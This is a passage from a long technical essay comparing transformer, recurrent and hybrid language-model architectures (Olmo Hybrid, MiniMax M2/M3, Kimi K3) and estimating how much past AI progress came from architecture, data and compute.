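| LBPP (programming) | 6.3 | 2.9 | 17.7 | 16.8 |
| DM Math | 15.7 | 13.2 | 23.6 | 23.4 |

The steadiest gains are on multiple-choice tests, many of which mainly test knowledge. The hybrid's code results are surprisingly weak. It was behind after pretraining and only 1.5 points ahead at the end, even though running a program is the standard example of a task that needs state tracking. This is weak evidence against the theory, because writing a program does not always require tracing one. Leads of half a point, as in mathematics and general question answering, could easily disappear in a second training run.

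The largest gain was on RULER, a set of artificial tasks such as finding planted facts in a long text. At 64,000 tokens, Olmo 3 scored 70.9 and Olmo Hybrid 85.0. But the developers had also changed the method for extending the models to longer texts. Olmo 3 used YaRN, which rescales the signals that attention layers use to locate each token. The released hybrid used DroPE, which removes those signals, because the developers expected the recurrent layers to convey word order. With YaRN, the hybrid scored 76.9, which is 6 points above Olmo 3 instead of 14. Merrill and colleagues give no score for Olmo 3 with DroPE. At 4,000 tokens, Olmo 3 was ahead by 95.8 to 92.2.

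Post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, reduced the hybrid's advantage. After training on long worked solutions, the hybrid led Olmo 3 by 80.5 to 74.9 on MMLU but trailed by 55.2 to 57.6 on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. Two further stages trained the models to answer without long reasoning, the second using preferred and rejected answers. After these stages, the hybrid trailed by 10.2 to 20.4 on AIME 2025 and by 57.3 to 69.3 on BBH. It led by 56.3 to 43.3 on AlpacaEval, a test of chat responses.

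Merrill and colleagues suspect that the cause lies in the training data, which Ai2 had chosen with Olmo 3 in mind, and in the software. Small rounding errors can build up as a recurrent layer updates its memory, and scores fell sharply under some standard settings. Both explanations are plausible, and better training recipes may close the gap. But current models get much of their reasoning ability from post-training, so an advantage that survives mostly in knowledge matters less than it appeared to from the pretraining figures.

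### Smaller runs under matched conditions

The developers also trained transformers, hybrids and purely recurrent models at seven sizes, from 60 million to 1 billion parameters, with identical data and optimiser settings. They measured the loss at five points in each run, from 10 to 160 tokens per parameter, and fitted the usual scaling law:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. A and B reflect how much loss remains because the model is too small or was trained on too little data, respectively. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, so it matters most for the limits reading. If a hybrid could learn something that a transformer never could, and it affected ordinary text, the transformer's E should be higher.

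Ai2's *Introducing Olmo Hybrid* (2026) acknowledges that when the developers let all five constants vary, the uncertainties were too wide to separate the architectures. The developers then fixed both exponents at 0.22 and fitted the rest. This gave B = 83.7 for the hybrid (95% interval 80.2 to 87.1) and 94.9 for the transformer (88.7 to 102.0). If the other terms were equal, the transformer would need about 1.8 times as many tokens to do as well ((94.9/83.7)^(1/0.22)). The estimates of E showed no advantage for the hybrid, at 1.60 against 1.57 for the transformer, with overlapping intervals.

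Merrill and colleagues project from the unconstrained fit that the hybrid's saving in tokens grows with size, from a factor of 1.3 at 1 billion parameters to 1.9 at 70 billion. The interval around 1.9 runs from 0.7 to 5.8, and a value below 1 would mean that the hybrid needs more tokens than the transformer. They also checked the law against Olmo 3 32B, which had a loss of 2.02 compared with a predicted 2.05. That error is small, but about as large as the difference in loss between the two 7-billion-parameter models (2.17 and 2.14).

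### How to mix the layers

Some of the gain from mixing layer types has little to do with recurrence. In *Hybrid Architectures for Language Models*, Bae, Acun and colleagues (2026) trained several models of about 1 billion parameters with the same amount of computation. A plain transformer had a loss of 2.750, a model that alternated whole Mamba and attention layers had 2.716, and a transformer with mostly sliding-window layers had 2.724. The sliding-window model achieved about three quarters of the improvement without any recurrent layers, partly because its layers need less computation per token, so it could train on more tokens. Olmo Hybrid had a harder comparison because its baseline, Olmo 3, already uses sliding windows.

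The best result, 2.709, came from layers in which half the heads perform attention, the other half run Mamba, and the layer combines their outputs. Olmo Hybrid uses the more common method of alternating whole layers. For that method, Bae and colleagues found the lowest loss with equal numbers of attention and Mamba layers, but they recommend about five Mamba layers per attention layer as a compromise between loss and speed. In Ai2's runs at 1 billion parameters, three recurrent layers per attention layer did slightly better than one or seven.

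The order of the layers also matters. Bae and colleagues found that their hybrid models performed worse than either pure design when attention came first. They suspect that early attention layers spread their weight almost evenly over the text, which clashes with Mamba's bias toward nearby tokens. In Olmo Hybrid, the first three layers are recurrent.

The two studies got different results for Mamba. Merrill and colleagues found that a hybrid with Mamba layers did better than the transformer at 760 million parameters but worse at 1 billion, while a hybrid with Gated DeltaNet beat the transformer at both sizes. Bae and colleagues found that Mamba hybrids still helped at 1 billion. The setups differ in many ways, so it is hard to say which result is more typical. A ranking can reverse between 760 million and 1 billion parameters, which is a reason for caution about any projection to 70 billion.

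### From expressive power to exam questions

It is odd that a layer suited to tracking swaps of five cups should raise exam scores, since few exam questions require that skill. Merrill and colleagues offer an explanation that builds on the quantization model of Eric Michaud and others, which treats text prediction as a very long list of separate tasks, such as completing a date or closing a quotation. Each token requires exactly one task, and a few tasks are common while most are rare. A network learns a task once it has seen enough relevant tokens. The total loss falls smoothly because many small, sudden improvements add up.

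To this, Merrill and colleagues add three assumptions:

- An architecture cannot express some fraction ε of the tasks, and this fraction is the same for common and rare tasks.
- Learning an expressible task lowers the loss on its tokens by Δ, while learning an inexpressible one lowers it by Δ′, which is no larger than Δ.
- An inexpressible task takes at least as many parameters and examples to learn, because the network has to approximate it with a large table of cases instead of a compact general method.

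The Olmo Hybrid paper then proves that, if inexpressible tasks are harder in these ways, a lower ε means a lower loss at every model size and every amount of data. The proof is fairly simple, and the result depends almost entirely on its assumptions, which the paper calls an idealisation. Real text may not divide into independent tasks, let alone one per token.

In this model, the loss that remains with unlimited resources is L₀ − (1 − ε)Δ − εΔ′, where L₀ is the loss on a task the network has not learned. The transformer is permanently worse if Δ′ is smaller than Δ, as the limits reading holds, but it can catch up if they are equal. Merrill and colleagues conclude that their measurements best fit the version in which Δ′ equals Δ and inexpressible tasks need more examples but no extra parameters. This version matches the efficiency reading, although the researchers' theory could have supported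 the limits reading.

By a rough calculation, the transformer would have to be unable to express about 8% of all tasks for this version to account for the measured difference in B. This assumes that the hybrid can express every task and that the transformer needs 100 times as many examples for a task it cannot express as for one it can. If it needs 1,000 times as many, the figure is about 4%. Either figure seems high if these tasks resemble the cup game, but more believable if they include simpler kinds of tracking.

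The explanation for gains on unrelated tasks also has a gap. The Olmo Hybrid paper suggests that a hybrid spends fewer parameters on tasks that are awkward for a transformer, leaving more for everything else. But in the version of this theory that best fits the paper's data, those tasks take no extra parameters. The gain on MMLU would then have to come from tracking that the exam questions require, or from something outside the theory.

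One of the developers' own tests fits the theory poorly. The small models could follow the cups reliably only with negative eigenvalues, so removing these should have eliminated much of the hybrid's advantage on ordinary text, but it made almost no difference. On a measure of prediction error at 1 billion parameters, the hybrid scored 0.669 with them and 0.667 without them, while the transformer scored 0.682.

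*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (November 2026) offers a possible answer. It divides state tracking into four levels, by analogy with variables in a program. At the first level, a variable gets its value once. At the second, a new value can replace the old one. At the third, the new value can depend on the old (x = x + 5), and at the fourth, variables can exchange values, as in the cup game. The paper proves that Gated DeltaNet can handle every second-level problem without negative eigenvalues, whereas the problems on which transformers are thought to generalise to longer inputs do not cover that level. Ordinary text is full of replaced values, such as a person's location in a story, so an advantage at the second level could explain why negative eigenvalues made no difference. Another possible answer is training stability. Sudden jumps in update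 size became more frequent during Olmo 3's training but not during Olmo Hybrid's.

### Which tokens the hybrid predicts better

Li and Merrill (2026), in *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level*, looked for the source of the gain in individual predictions. They gave Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid the same passages of prose, Python, HTML and LaTeX and compared the two models' losses at every token. The hybrid did slightly better on most kinds of token. Its loss was lower by 0.038 on content words such as nouns and verbs, which means it gave the correct word about 4% more probability, and by 0.024 on function words such as "of" and "the". This difference remained after they controlled for word frequency, difficulty and repetition. Function words come from short lists, so there is less room for error once a model has predicted that, for example, a preposition comes next.

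The hybrid's advantage was smaller on closing brackets than on opening ones in every domain, and it almost vanished when a token completed a long phrase that had already appeared. Attention is well suited to both cases because the correct token depends on earlier text that the model can look up.

Li and Merrill then wrote artificial passages to test this pattern, with 32 to 1,024 tokens between a clue and the point where the model had to use it. The hybrid was usually better at choosing "he" or "she" for a person introduced earlier. It was also better at recalling which of two entities had a given attribute, a task on which the transformer fell below chance at some intermediate distances. The transformer was better at closing brackets at every distance. Li and Merrill suggest that recurrent layers help a model keep track of who and what a text is about, but they call this explanation speculative.

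Average loss can hide such differences. In Ai2's runs at 1 billion parameters, a purely recurrent model had roughly the same average loss as the transformer. It was better on content words that did not complete a repeated phrase, but clearly worse on repeated five-token phrases.

### New abilities or cheaper training

The state tracking that the theorems predict is the obvious candidate for a new ability, but so far it has appeared only in models trained specifically for it. In *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*, small models with recurrent layers learned the first three levels and kept working on much longer sequences, while transformers failed to do so even at the first level. The open pretrained models, including hybrids, failed completely at the fourth level. Versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini also dropped to almost zero on its hardest problems.

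Li and Merrill's entity test is a weaker candidate because it involves remembering an attribute that never changes. This resembles the benchmark's first level, on which all the open pretrained architectures did well.

A transformer can also outperform Olmo Hybrid if it is trained with more computation. In the comparison by Merrill and colleagues, Alibaba's Qwen 3 8B, a transformer with no recurrent layers, used more than six times as much training computation as Olmo Hybrid. It scored 67.2 in mathematics against Olmo Hybrid's 55.1, 46.2 in code against 32.4, and 90.1 on RULER at 32,000 tokens against 86.4. The two models were trained on different data, so the comparison shows that a transformer can reach these scores, but not how much extra computation it needs to do so.

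Olmo Hybrid is therefore good evidence for the efficiency reading. Recurrent layers made pretraining substantially more efficient at 7 billion parameters, and the gain is too large to dismiss because of small differences in data and schedule. Olmo Hybrid also gives some support to the progress reading, since the new layers fitted into an existing transformer without a redesign. It gives almost none to the limits reading, because neither the benchmarks nor the scaling fits showed an advantage that a transformer could not match with more training.

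It is uncertain whether the saving persists in frontier models. The controlled runs stop at 1 billion parameters, the projections beyond that are very imprecise, and the developers had not yet trained the hybrid with the reinforcement learning that frontier models receive. Companies that train far larger models, such as Moonshot with Kimi K3, have had to choose an architecture with much more money at stake.

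## MiniMax and Moonshot, opposite decisions about hybrid models

On 30 October 2025, two Chinese AI companies published opposite conclusions about hybrid models. MiniMax had already released two hybrid models, Text-01 and M1, but explained why its new model, M2, used full attention in every layer. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, reported that a hybrid had beaten full attention in a fair comparison for the first time. Nine months later it released Kimi K3, then the largest open-weight model, with the same mix of layers as that hybrid.

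### MiniMax's return to full attention

Text-01 and M1 mixed ordinary attention with Lightning Attention, a simple recurrent layer. On the usual tests of the time, including MMLU and a benchmark of long documents, the hybrid did as well as a pure transformer, as had smaller trial models. According to MiniMax (2025), its weakness appeared only at larger scale, as "clear deficits in complex, multi-hop reasoning tasks", which require a model to connect several separate pieces of information. The engineers devised substitute measurements for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention on them. They had not tested whether these measurements would still predict real performance in a bigger model.

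MiniMax did not establish whether a hybrid M2 would have been worse, because it decided that a reliable test would take too much computation. Harder tasks need far more trial computation before a difference stands out from the noise. The company's post gives no scores for the multi-hop weakness, so outsiders cannot tell how large it was. Multi-hop tasks resemble the chains of lookups in Ye and colleagues' theorem, but that theorem covers only impossibly long prompts, so it cannot explain a weakness in a real model.

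MiniMax also had practical reasons. A recurrent layer updates the same numbers at every token, which makes it sensitive to rounding, and M1 had serious precision problems during reinforcement learning. The software for serving such models was also immature. Servers save a lot of work through prefix caching, which reuses stored results when many requests begin with the same text, as a coding agent's requests usually do. An attention cache has a separate entry for each token, so a server can reuse the entries up to the point where two requests diverge, but a recurrent memory can be reused only if the server saved a copy at the right point. Speculative decoding, in which a fast helper drafts several tokens and the main model checks them together, is also harder with a recurrent memory, because the server has to undo the updates for rejected tokens. MiniMax thought these problems looked solvable.

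### The sliding-window trials

MiniMax's published numbers come from other experiments, which involved no recurrent layers. Engineers took a model already trained with full attention, limited some of its attention to a sliding window, and continued pretraining for hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), the technical report, compares the result with the full-attention version. The last three rows of the table show scores after fine-tuning.

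| Test | Full attention | With sliding windows |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| Finding common words, 32,000 tokens | 99 | 99 |
| Finding common words, 128,000 tokens | 90 | 72 |
| Finding several planted facts, 128,000 tokens | 99 | 93 |
| Translating a rare language into English from reference material | 60.0 | 45.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 54.7 | 50.2 |
| τ²-Bench, telecom customer service | 32.5 | 21.0 |
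| τ²-Bench, retail customer service | 62.3 | 67.5 |

The damage is mostly in long texts. In *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes*, Raschka points out that the results on shorter texts are mixed, and he interprets the company's complaints about software as describing limits of current implementations.

Some attention heads specialise in looking up earlier text. They form early in pretraining, and MiniMax found that later training could hardly change them. Its trial therefore mainly tested whether a transformer could be converted to a mixture, which is different from training a mixture from the start. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion about sliding windows. It reports that mixtures using them match or exceed full attention because of a learned "attention sink", which lets a head give little or no weight to any token. MiniMax had said that sinks were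 not the cause of its problem.

### M3 and sparse attention

With M3, in June 2026, MiniMax replaced full attention in most layers with sparse attention instead of bringing back recurrent layers. In sparse attention, each token attends to a small selection of the earlier text. In M3 this text is selected by content, whereas a sliding window always selects the latest tokens, so M3 can still attend to a name on the first page of a long document.

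*MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. A small index, with far fewer heads than the main attention, compares the current token with every earlier one. It divides the text into blocks of 128 tokens and gives each block the score of its highest-scoring token. The layer keeps 16 blocks, always including the current one, and performs ordinary attention on their tokens, of which there are at most 2,048. Choosing the top 16 has no useful gradient, so prediction errors alone cannot train the index. The developers therefore also train it to match the main attention's weights.

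They tested this on a 109-billion-parameter model with a budget of 3 trillion training tokens. The sparse version trained from scratch scored higher than full attention on MMLU (67.2 against 67.0) and on RULER at 32,000 tokens (77.5 against 75.0), but lower on BBH (66.6 against 67.7). They also converted a full-attention model partway through training. After further training on long texts, the converted model matched full attention on RULER at 128,000 tokens (72.1 against 72.0) and trailed slightly on HELMET, another long-text benchmark (45.9 against 46.5). Lai and colleagues acknowledge a remaining gap in retrieval. Still, this conversion went far better than the sliding-window conversion, which suggests that the earlier trouble came largely from cutting off distant text.

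At about a million tokens, sparse attention needs 28.4 times less attention computation per token. The measured speed-up is smaller, at 14.2 times for reading a prompt and 7.6 times for writing. The saving also has a ceiling, because the index still looks at every earlier token. If the index vectors contain 128 numbers each, which reproduces the figure of 28.4, the ratio for a text of N tokens is

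(2·64·128·N) / (4·128·N + 4·64·128·2,048)

and it can approach 32 but never exceed it. The first term below the line is the index, which already accounts for almost nine tenths of the remaining work at a million tokens. The layer also keeps the whole cache, since any block may be needed later. Recurrent layers save that memory as well.

### Kimi Delta Attention

Moonshot's recurrent layer, Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), is a refinement of Gated DeltaNet. In Gated DeltaNet a single factor α fades the whole memory at each token. KDA has a separate factor for each component of the key, which makes 128 factors per head in K3. With the same symbols as before, and D for a grid that has these factors on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the update in *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) becomes

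S(t) = S(t−1)·D + β·[v − S(t−1)·D·k]·kᵀ

Each part of the memory now fades at its own rate, set by a separate factor, and the correction toward the new value works as before. If all the factors are equal, this is Gated DeltaNet again. Otherwise, one part of the memory can keep a person's name while another tracks the current sentence. A part with a factor of 0.999 keeps 37% of its contents after 1,000 tokens, while one with a factor of 0.9 has lost almost everything after 100.

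A fixed memory still cannot return an exact token from far back, so every three KDA layers are followed by one layer of multi-head latent attention (MLA), which is full attention with a compressed cache. *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a saving of up to 75% in cache memory, because only a quarter of the layers have a cache that grows with the text.

Zhang and colleagues trained a hybrid with 48 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active per token, and compared it with a full-attention model trained with an identical recipe. They report that the hybrid scored higher on every task they evaluated, including long texts and reinforcement learning, and generated text up to six times as fast at a million tokens. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, full attention scored 47.2, a hybrid with Gated DeltaNet 47.9 and the hybrid with KDA 51.0, according to a chart in *Kimi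 Linear*. If that test is typical, switching to a hybrid gained little by itself, and most of the improvement came from KDA's finer control of forgetting.

Results on small artificial tasks support the same conclusion. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, from the newsletter codepointer, reports that KDA reached full accuracy in about a third of the training steps that Gated DeltaNet needed on two such tasks, reversing a sequence and recalling the value stored under a key. Moonshot designed both the layer and the comparison, which is a reason for some caution, but this is closer to a matched ablation than anything MiniMax published about its recurrent layers.

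### From Kimi Linear to Kimi K3

Kimi K3 appeared in July 2026 with 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active per token. It has 69 KDA layers and 24 MLA layers. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* calls it essentially a scaled-up production version of Kimi Linear. It has nearly sixty times as many total parameters as Kimi Linear, and the weakness in MiniMax's hybrid had become apparent with this kind of increase in scale.

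The memory saving carried over to K3. SGLang, a serving software project, puts K3's cache at 27 kilobytes per token, compared with 105 if all 93 layers used MLA. For a million tokens, that is about 27 gigabytes instead of 105. The recurrent layers also need about 220 megabytes per request, regardless of length, so codepointer calculates that the hybrid uses more memory than an all-MLA version for requests under roughly 2,900 tokens.

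Moonshot also solved some of the problems that had put MiniMax off. It wrote a prefix cache for KDA and contributed it to vLLM, a widely used serving program. vLLM (2026) prepared support for K3 with Moonshot, Nvidia and AMD before the weights came out. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that more than 90% of input tokens in coding work come from the cache. Cached tokens cost $0.30 per million instead of $3.00, so at 90% input averages $0.57 per million. Without a working prefix cache, a hybrid could have lost on price even though its layers need less computation. Moonshot also put a lower limit on KDA's fading factors, which keeps the numbers in a range that fast, low-precision hardware can handle.

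Moonshot reports that K3 has about 2.5 times the scaling efficiency of its predecessor, K2, meaning that it gets the same performance from much less training computation. It credits KDA, Attention Residuals (a new way of passing information between layers), a sparser mixture of experts, and better data and training methods. The hybrid design's share of the gain is unknown. According to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, earlier experiments found that Attention Residuals alone saved 20% of training computation, a factor of 1.25. If that held at K3's size and the gains multiply, KDA, the experts, the data and the training methods together account for the remaining factor of 2. KDA could have contributed only a little of this and been worth including mainly because it reduces the computing resources needed for long texts.

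K3 did not overtake the best closed models. Moonshot itself placed it behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and codepointer reports similar results from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, whose index had K3 at 57.1, Fable 5 at 59.9 and Sol at 58.9. The next open model, GLM-5.2, scored 51.1. K3 trailed the closed models by more on some hard scientific questions. *Kimi K3*, arxiviq's summary of the technical report, lists a score of 23.4% for K3 on CritPt, a set of physics research problems, against 32.3% for Sol. These results are weak evidence about hybrid models, because the closed laboratories do not disclose what layers their models use and K3's lead over other open models may owe a lot to its size.

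The K3 summary also gives the range of KDA's fading factors and β, which both lie between 0 and 1. K3 therefore lacks the negative eigenvalues that a recurrent layer needs to follow the five cups. Its recurrent layers may help in other ways, but they do not provide the ability described in the theorems.

### Other open models of 2026

Neither company's choice became the standard. The table shows what some of the main open models of 2026 mix.

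| Model | Recurrent layers | Attention layers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 (Alibaba) | Gated DeltaNet, 3 in every 4 | Full, 1 in every 4 |
| Nemotron 3 Super (Nvidia) | 40 Mamba | 8 full |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 69 KDA | 24 full, with a compressed cache |
| GLM-5.3-Flash (Z.ai) | 34 KDA | 11 sparse |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | None | Two kinds of compressed attention, one of them sparse |
| MiniMax-M3 | None | 57 sparse, 3 full |
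| MiMo-V2.6-Pro (Xiaomi) | None | 60 sliding-window, 10 full |
| K2-Horizon | None | Full in every layer |

*The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) surveys 58 releases whose attention design is public. It classes 9 of the 25 releases from 2024 and 2025 as hybrid, and 17 of the 27 from the first nine months of 2026. Its definition of hybrid is broader than the one used here, because it includes models that mix full attention with sliding windows or combine two kinds of sparse attention. Of the eleven models it lists among the strongest open models in September 2026, only five contain recurrent layers, and three of those are versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.8.

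All eleven keep some way of looking up individual earlier tokens. Tan and colleagues conclude that designs are diversifying, but warn that a model's rank is weak evidence about its attention design because size and training differ too. K2-Horizon, which is not a Moonshot model despite its name, shows that a transformer can still be competitive. It uses full attention throughout and activates only 23 billion parameters per token. *K2-Horizon* (2026) ranks it first or second among open models on most tests of coding and agents, though it was weaker on expert science.

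The two companies' designs have also become more similar. In November 2026 Moonshot released K3.1 Pro, which keeps the 69 KDA layers but replaces the 24 full-attention layers with sparse ones. According to Raschka, each sparse layer selects up to 2,048 earlier positions for every query, the same number as in M3. Moonshot has therefore adopted MiniMax's way of reducing the computation attention requires, but MiniMax has so far not returned to recurrence.

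### Why the results conflict

MiniMax and Moonshot tested different recurrent layers, which explains some of their disagreement. MiniMax's poor results with recurrence involved Lightning Attention, whose update is S(t) = γ·S(t−1) + v·kᵀ with a fixed γ for each head. This update fades old contents at a constant rate and adds new ones on top. If a document changes a person's address, the old and new addresses blend until the old one has faded. Moonshot's KDA removes the old value before adding the new one. The failure of the cruder Lightning Attention at large scale is therefore weak evidence about KDA.

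Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) offer a more general explanation in *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*. They trained a full-attention transformer and six hybrids under the same conditions. Each hybrid alternated full attention with one kind of layer that needs less computation: sliding-window attention over 128, 512 or 2,048 tokens, Lightning Attention, Mamba or Gated DeltaNet. On ordinary text, the losses were almost the same. On long texts, the hybrids differed considerably early in training, but the differences shrank as training continued, and all six ended up close to the transformer.

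To find out which layers were responsible, Qiao and colleagues took the trained models and limited one type of layer at a time to roughly the last 2,048 tokens. Limiting the recurrent layers barely affected predictions on long texts, but limiting the full-attention layers made them much worse. The attention layers were doing nearly all the long-range lookup, and the other layers mostly affected how fast the attention layers learned to do it.

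Oddly, the mixture with the largest window was the slowest to learn long-range lookup, an effect the paper calls "Large-Window Laziness". A window of 2,048 tokens already contains most of what helps to predict the next word, so training puts little pressure on the full-attention layers to search further back. With a window of 128 tokens, they have to do so from the start of training.

Two laboratories can therefore test similar mixtures and disagree because one stopped training earlier, chose a larger window or converted a model whose lookup heads had already formed. Position signals also affect the results. When Qiao and colleagues removed them from the full-attention layers of the 128-token mixture, its RULER score at 16,000 tokens rose from 46.1 to 52.9 in their largest model. Kimi Linear and K3 also leave them out, which may partly explain their strength on long texts.

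It is hard to say how far this carries over to K3. The largest model in the study had 0.66 billion parameters, and Qiao and colleagues did not test KDA. They also measured long-text ability mainly by how well a model predicts certain words, and a good average could hide the multi-hop failures that MiniMax noticed only at scale. Their finding that losses on ordinary text coincide also conflicts with Kimi Linear's gains on short tests and with the result for Olmo Hybrid, a hybrid model trained against a matching transformer. The division of labour is better supported, with attention doing the exact lookup and the other layers handling the rest with less computation.

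### A race to save compute

MiniMax thought that nobody would bother with linear or sparse attention if computation were unlimited, and called the whole effort "a race to save compute". This is the efficiency reading, and it comes from a company that had tried both options and had no obvious reason to play down its own earlier invention.

K3 mostly strengthens that reading. It shows that a hybrid can work at 2.8 trillion parameters, so not all hybrids share the weakness of MiniMax's earlier models, and its clearest gains are in memory, speed and price. Raschka likewise describes nearly all of K3's changes as efficiency measures, with Attention Residuals as the exception. Kimi Linear provides the one result against that reading, because its hybrid scored higher after identical training, which lower serving costs alone would not explain. But this is still a gain in training efficiency unless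 the gap would remain after more training, and Moonshot has not reported a test of that.

The progress reading also has some support. Long contexts that need less compute make it practical to train agents on tasks that run for hours, and Moonshot used its savings partly for this. An agent may learn things from such training that its developers could not otherwise have afforded to teach it. The two companies' decisions give very little support to the limits reading. MiniMax dropped recurrence because an earlier hybrid had shown weaknesses in multi-hop reasoning, and it could not find out at a reasonable cost whether a larger hybrid would have the same weaknesses. Moonshot kept attention in a quarter of its layers because the model could not rely on recurrent layers alone. Both companies' doubts were about the replacement for attention, and a model with full attention in every layer was still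 competitive in the autumn of 2026.

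## How much of AI's progress came from architecture

The progress reading and the limits reading share the assumption that architecture makes a large difference to what AI can do. Past progress offers a way to check this assumption. Language models improved greatly between 2012 and 2023, and researchers have tried to work out how much of the improvement came from better designs and how much from larger budgets and better data.

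*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard estimate. It uses data on existing models to estimate that the computation required for a given level of performance halved about every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3), a 22,000-fold reduction over the period studied. The method resembles the way economists measure productivity, because it counts any improvement that growth in computation cannot explain as algorithmic progress. It therefore cannot identify which inventions were responsible.

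### Old parts in a new transformer

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for those inventions by experiment. They replaced newer components with older ones, one at a time, in a modern transformer with only 3.6 million parameters, and measured how much computation each newer component saved in reaching the same loss.

| Newer component | Older component | Saving |
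|---|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers before each layer | Rescaling them after it | 1.87× |
| AdamW, a method of adjusting parameters | Plain gradient descent | 1.67× |
| Rotary position signals | Sinusoidal position signals | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU, a function inside feed-forward layers | GeLU | 1.17× |
| Newer learning-rate schedule | Older schedule | under 1.05× |

All of these except AdamW are differences between the modern transformer and a 2017-style one. If the individual savings multiplied, the modern version would save a factor of 3.55, but a direct comparison gave only 1.33. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that an old component works less well alongside new ones than it did alongside other old ones. If so, experiments that remove one component at a time would exaggerate each one's value.

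They also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory network), the leading kind of recurrent network for text before 2017, and found the transformer 7.9 times more efficient. Published estimates give further gains by factors of about 2 from mixtures of experts, 3 from better data and 1.6 from better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 76, which is still 290 times too small to explain the 22,000.

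### Shifts and slopes

The missing factor could be real if some inventions save more in large training runs than in small ones. Suppose that the part of the loss that further training can remove, R, falls as a power of the computation C:

R(C) = a · C^(−γ)

On a graph with logarithmic axes this is a straight line, whose height depends on a and whose slope depends on γ. Let C = 1 be a small trial run. The following numbers are purely illustrative. An existing design has a = 1 and γ = 0.10, design A has a = 0.933 and the same γ, and design B has a = 1.02 and γ = 0.11. To match a new design trained with computation C, the existing one needs more computation by a factor of

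saving(C) = a^(−1/0.10) · C^(γ/0.10 − 1)

| Size of training run | Saving with A | Saving with B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the trial) | 2.0× | 0.8× |
| 1,000 | 2.0× | 1.6× |
| 1,000,000 | 2.0× | 3.3× |
| 1,000,000,000 | 2.0× | 6.5× |

Design A shifts the line without changing its slope, so it halves the computation needed at every size. Design B changes the slope, but in the trial the existing design matches it with about a fifth less computation, and B overtakes A only in runs more than 7,000 times as large. A laboratory that judged by the trial alone would adopt A and drop B.

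Small experiments can also make a change look useful when it does little at scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites a study in which filtering the training data helped when computation was limited, but with enough computation it was best not to filter at all.

### From LSTMs to transformers

Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of up to 29 million parameters on the same text to measure their scaling slopes. The exponents were 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for a 2017-style transformer and 0.093 for a modern transformer. At these values, each tenfold increase in computation multiplies the modern transformer's advantage over the LSTM by about 2.4 (10^(0.093/0.067 − 1)).

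They then extrapolated to a 2023 training budget of 1.3 × 10^22 floating-point operations, the calculations that researchers count to measure training computation. At that budget, they attribute a factor of 352 to the switch from LSTMs to transformers, 3.7 to a better division of the budget between model size and data, and 2.6 to improvements that help equally at every budget. Multiplied together, these come to about 3,360, which leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained.

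Because these savings multiply, Gundlach and colleagues compare their logarithms. On that scale, the switch to the transformer accounts for 72% of the explained gain. Another 16% comes from dividing the computing budget better between model size and data, which is not a change of architecture. In 2020, OpenAI's researchers advised putting most extra computation into larger models, but in 2022 DeepMind's researchers showed with their Chinchilla model that model size and data should grow together.

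Most of the explained gain therefore came from one architectural change, and many later refinements added little. Much of the apparent progress after 2017 required no new invention. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers. Compared with LSTMs, the series becomes about 63% more efficient each year, but it stays twice as efficient as ordinary transformers throughout.

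The experiments also suggest that an LSTM could match transformers with enough computation, as the efficiency reading predicts. The loss that would remain with unlimited computation came out near 1.9 for the LSTM and for both transformers. But catching up would have required a training run hundreds of times as large as those of 2023, which nobody would have paid for, so the difference in slope determined which models people could build.

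### Doubts about the figures

Anson Ho, first author on the 2024 estimate, found this explanation plausible but incomplete in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. The LSTM experiments used fewer than 10^17 operations, so the conclusion depends on "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude". Ho also objected that the study did not test data improvements experimentally and left out post-training.

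The total is sensitive to the gap between the two exponents. When Gundlach and colleagues varied that gap by 25% in either direction, holding the measured loss at 10^16 operations fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The transformer and the Chinchilla correction still accounted for most of it. Better tuning of LSTMs might also narrow the gap, since few people have studied how to scale them.

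Forethought argues that Gundlach and colleagues understate the importance of scale. They assumed a fixed twofold saving from mixtures of experts, but Forethought cites one study that found a sevenfold saving at 10^22 operations and another that found a twentyfold saving at 10^20. In both, the saving grew with scale. These estimates conflict sharply, but if either is roughly right, architecture contributed more after 2017 than the factor of 2.6 implies.

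Data may have mattered more than any of these later changes. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with combinations of model recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 operations, newer data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and newer recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. All the recipes were for transformers, so this result is consistent with the large gain from replacing LSTMs. Patel and Han also warn that clean data may help small models more than large ones, which have spare capacity.

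*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past inventions mostly favoured large training runs, but suggests that researchers may have developed those inventions because computing budgets were growing. With fixed budgets, they might have looked for other kinds of improvement. The record is therefore only weak evidence that few good designs exist for small budgets.

### The bitter lesson

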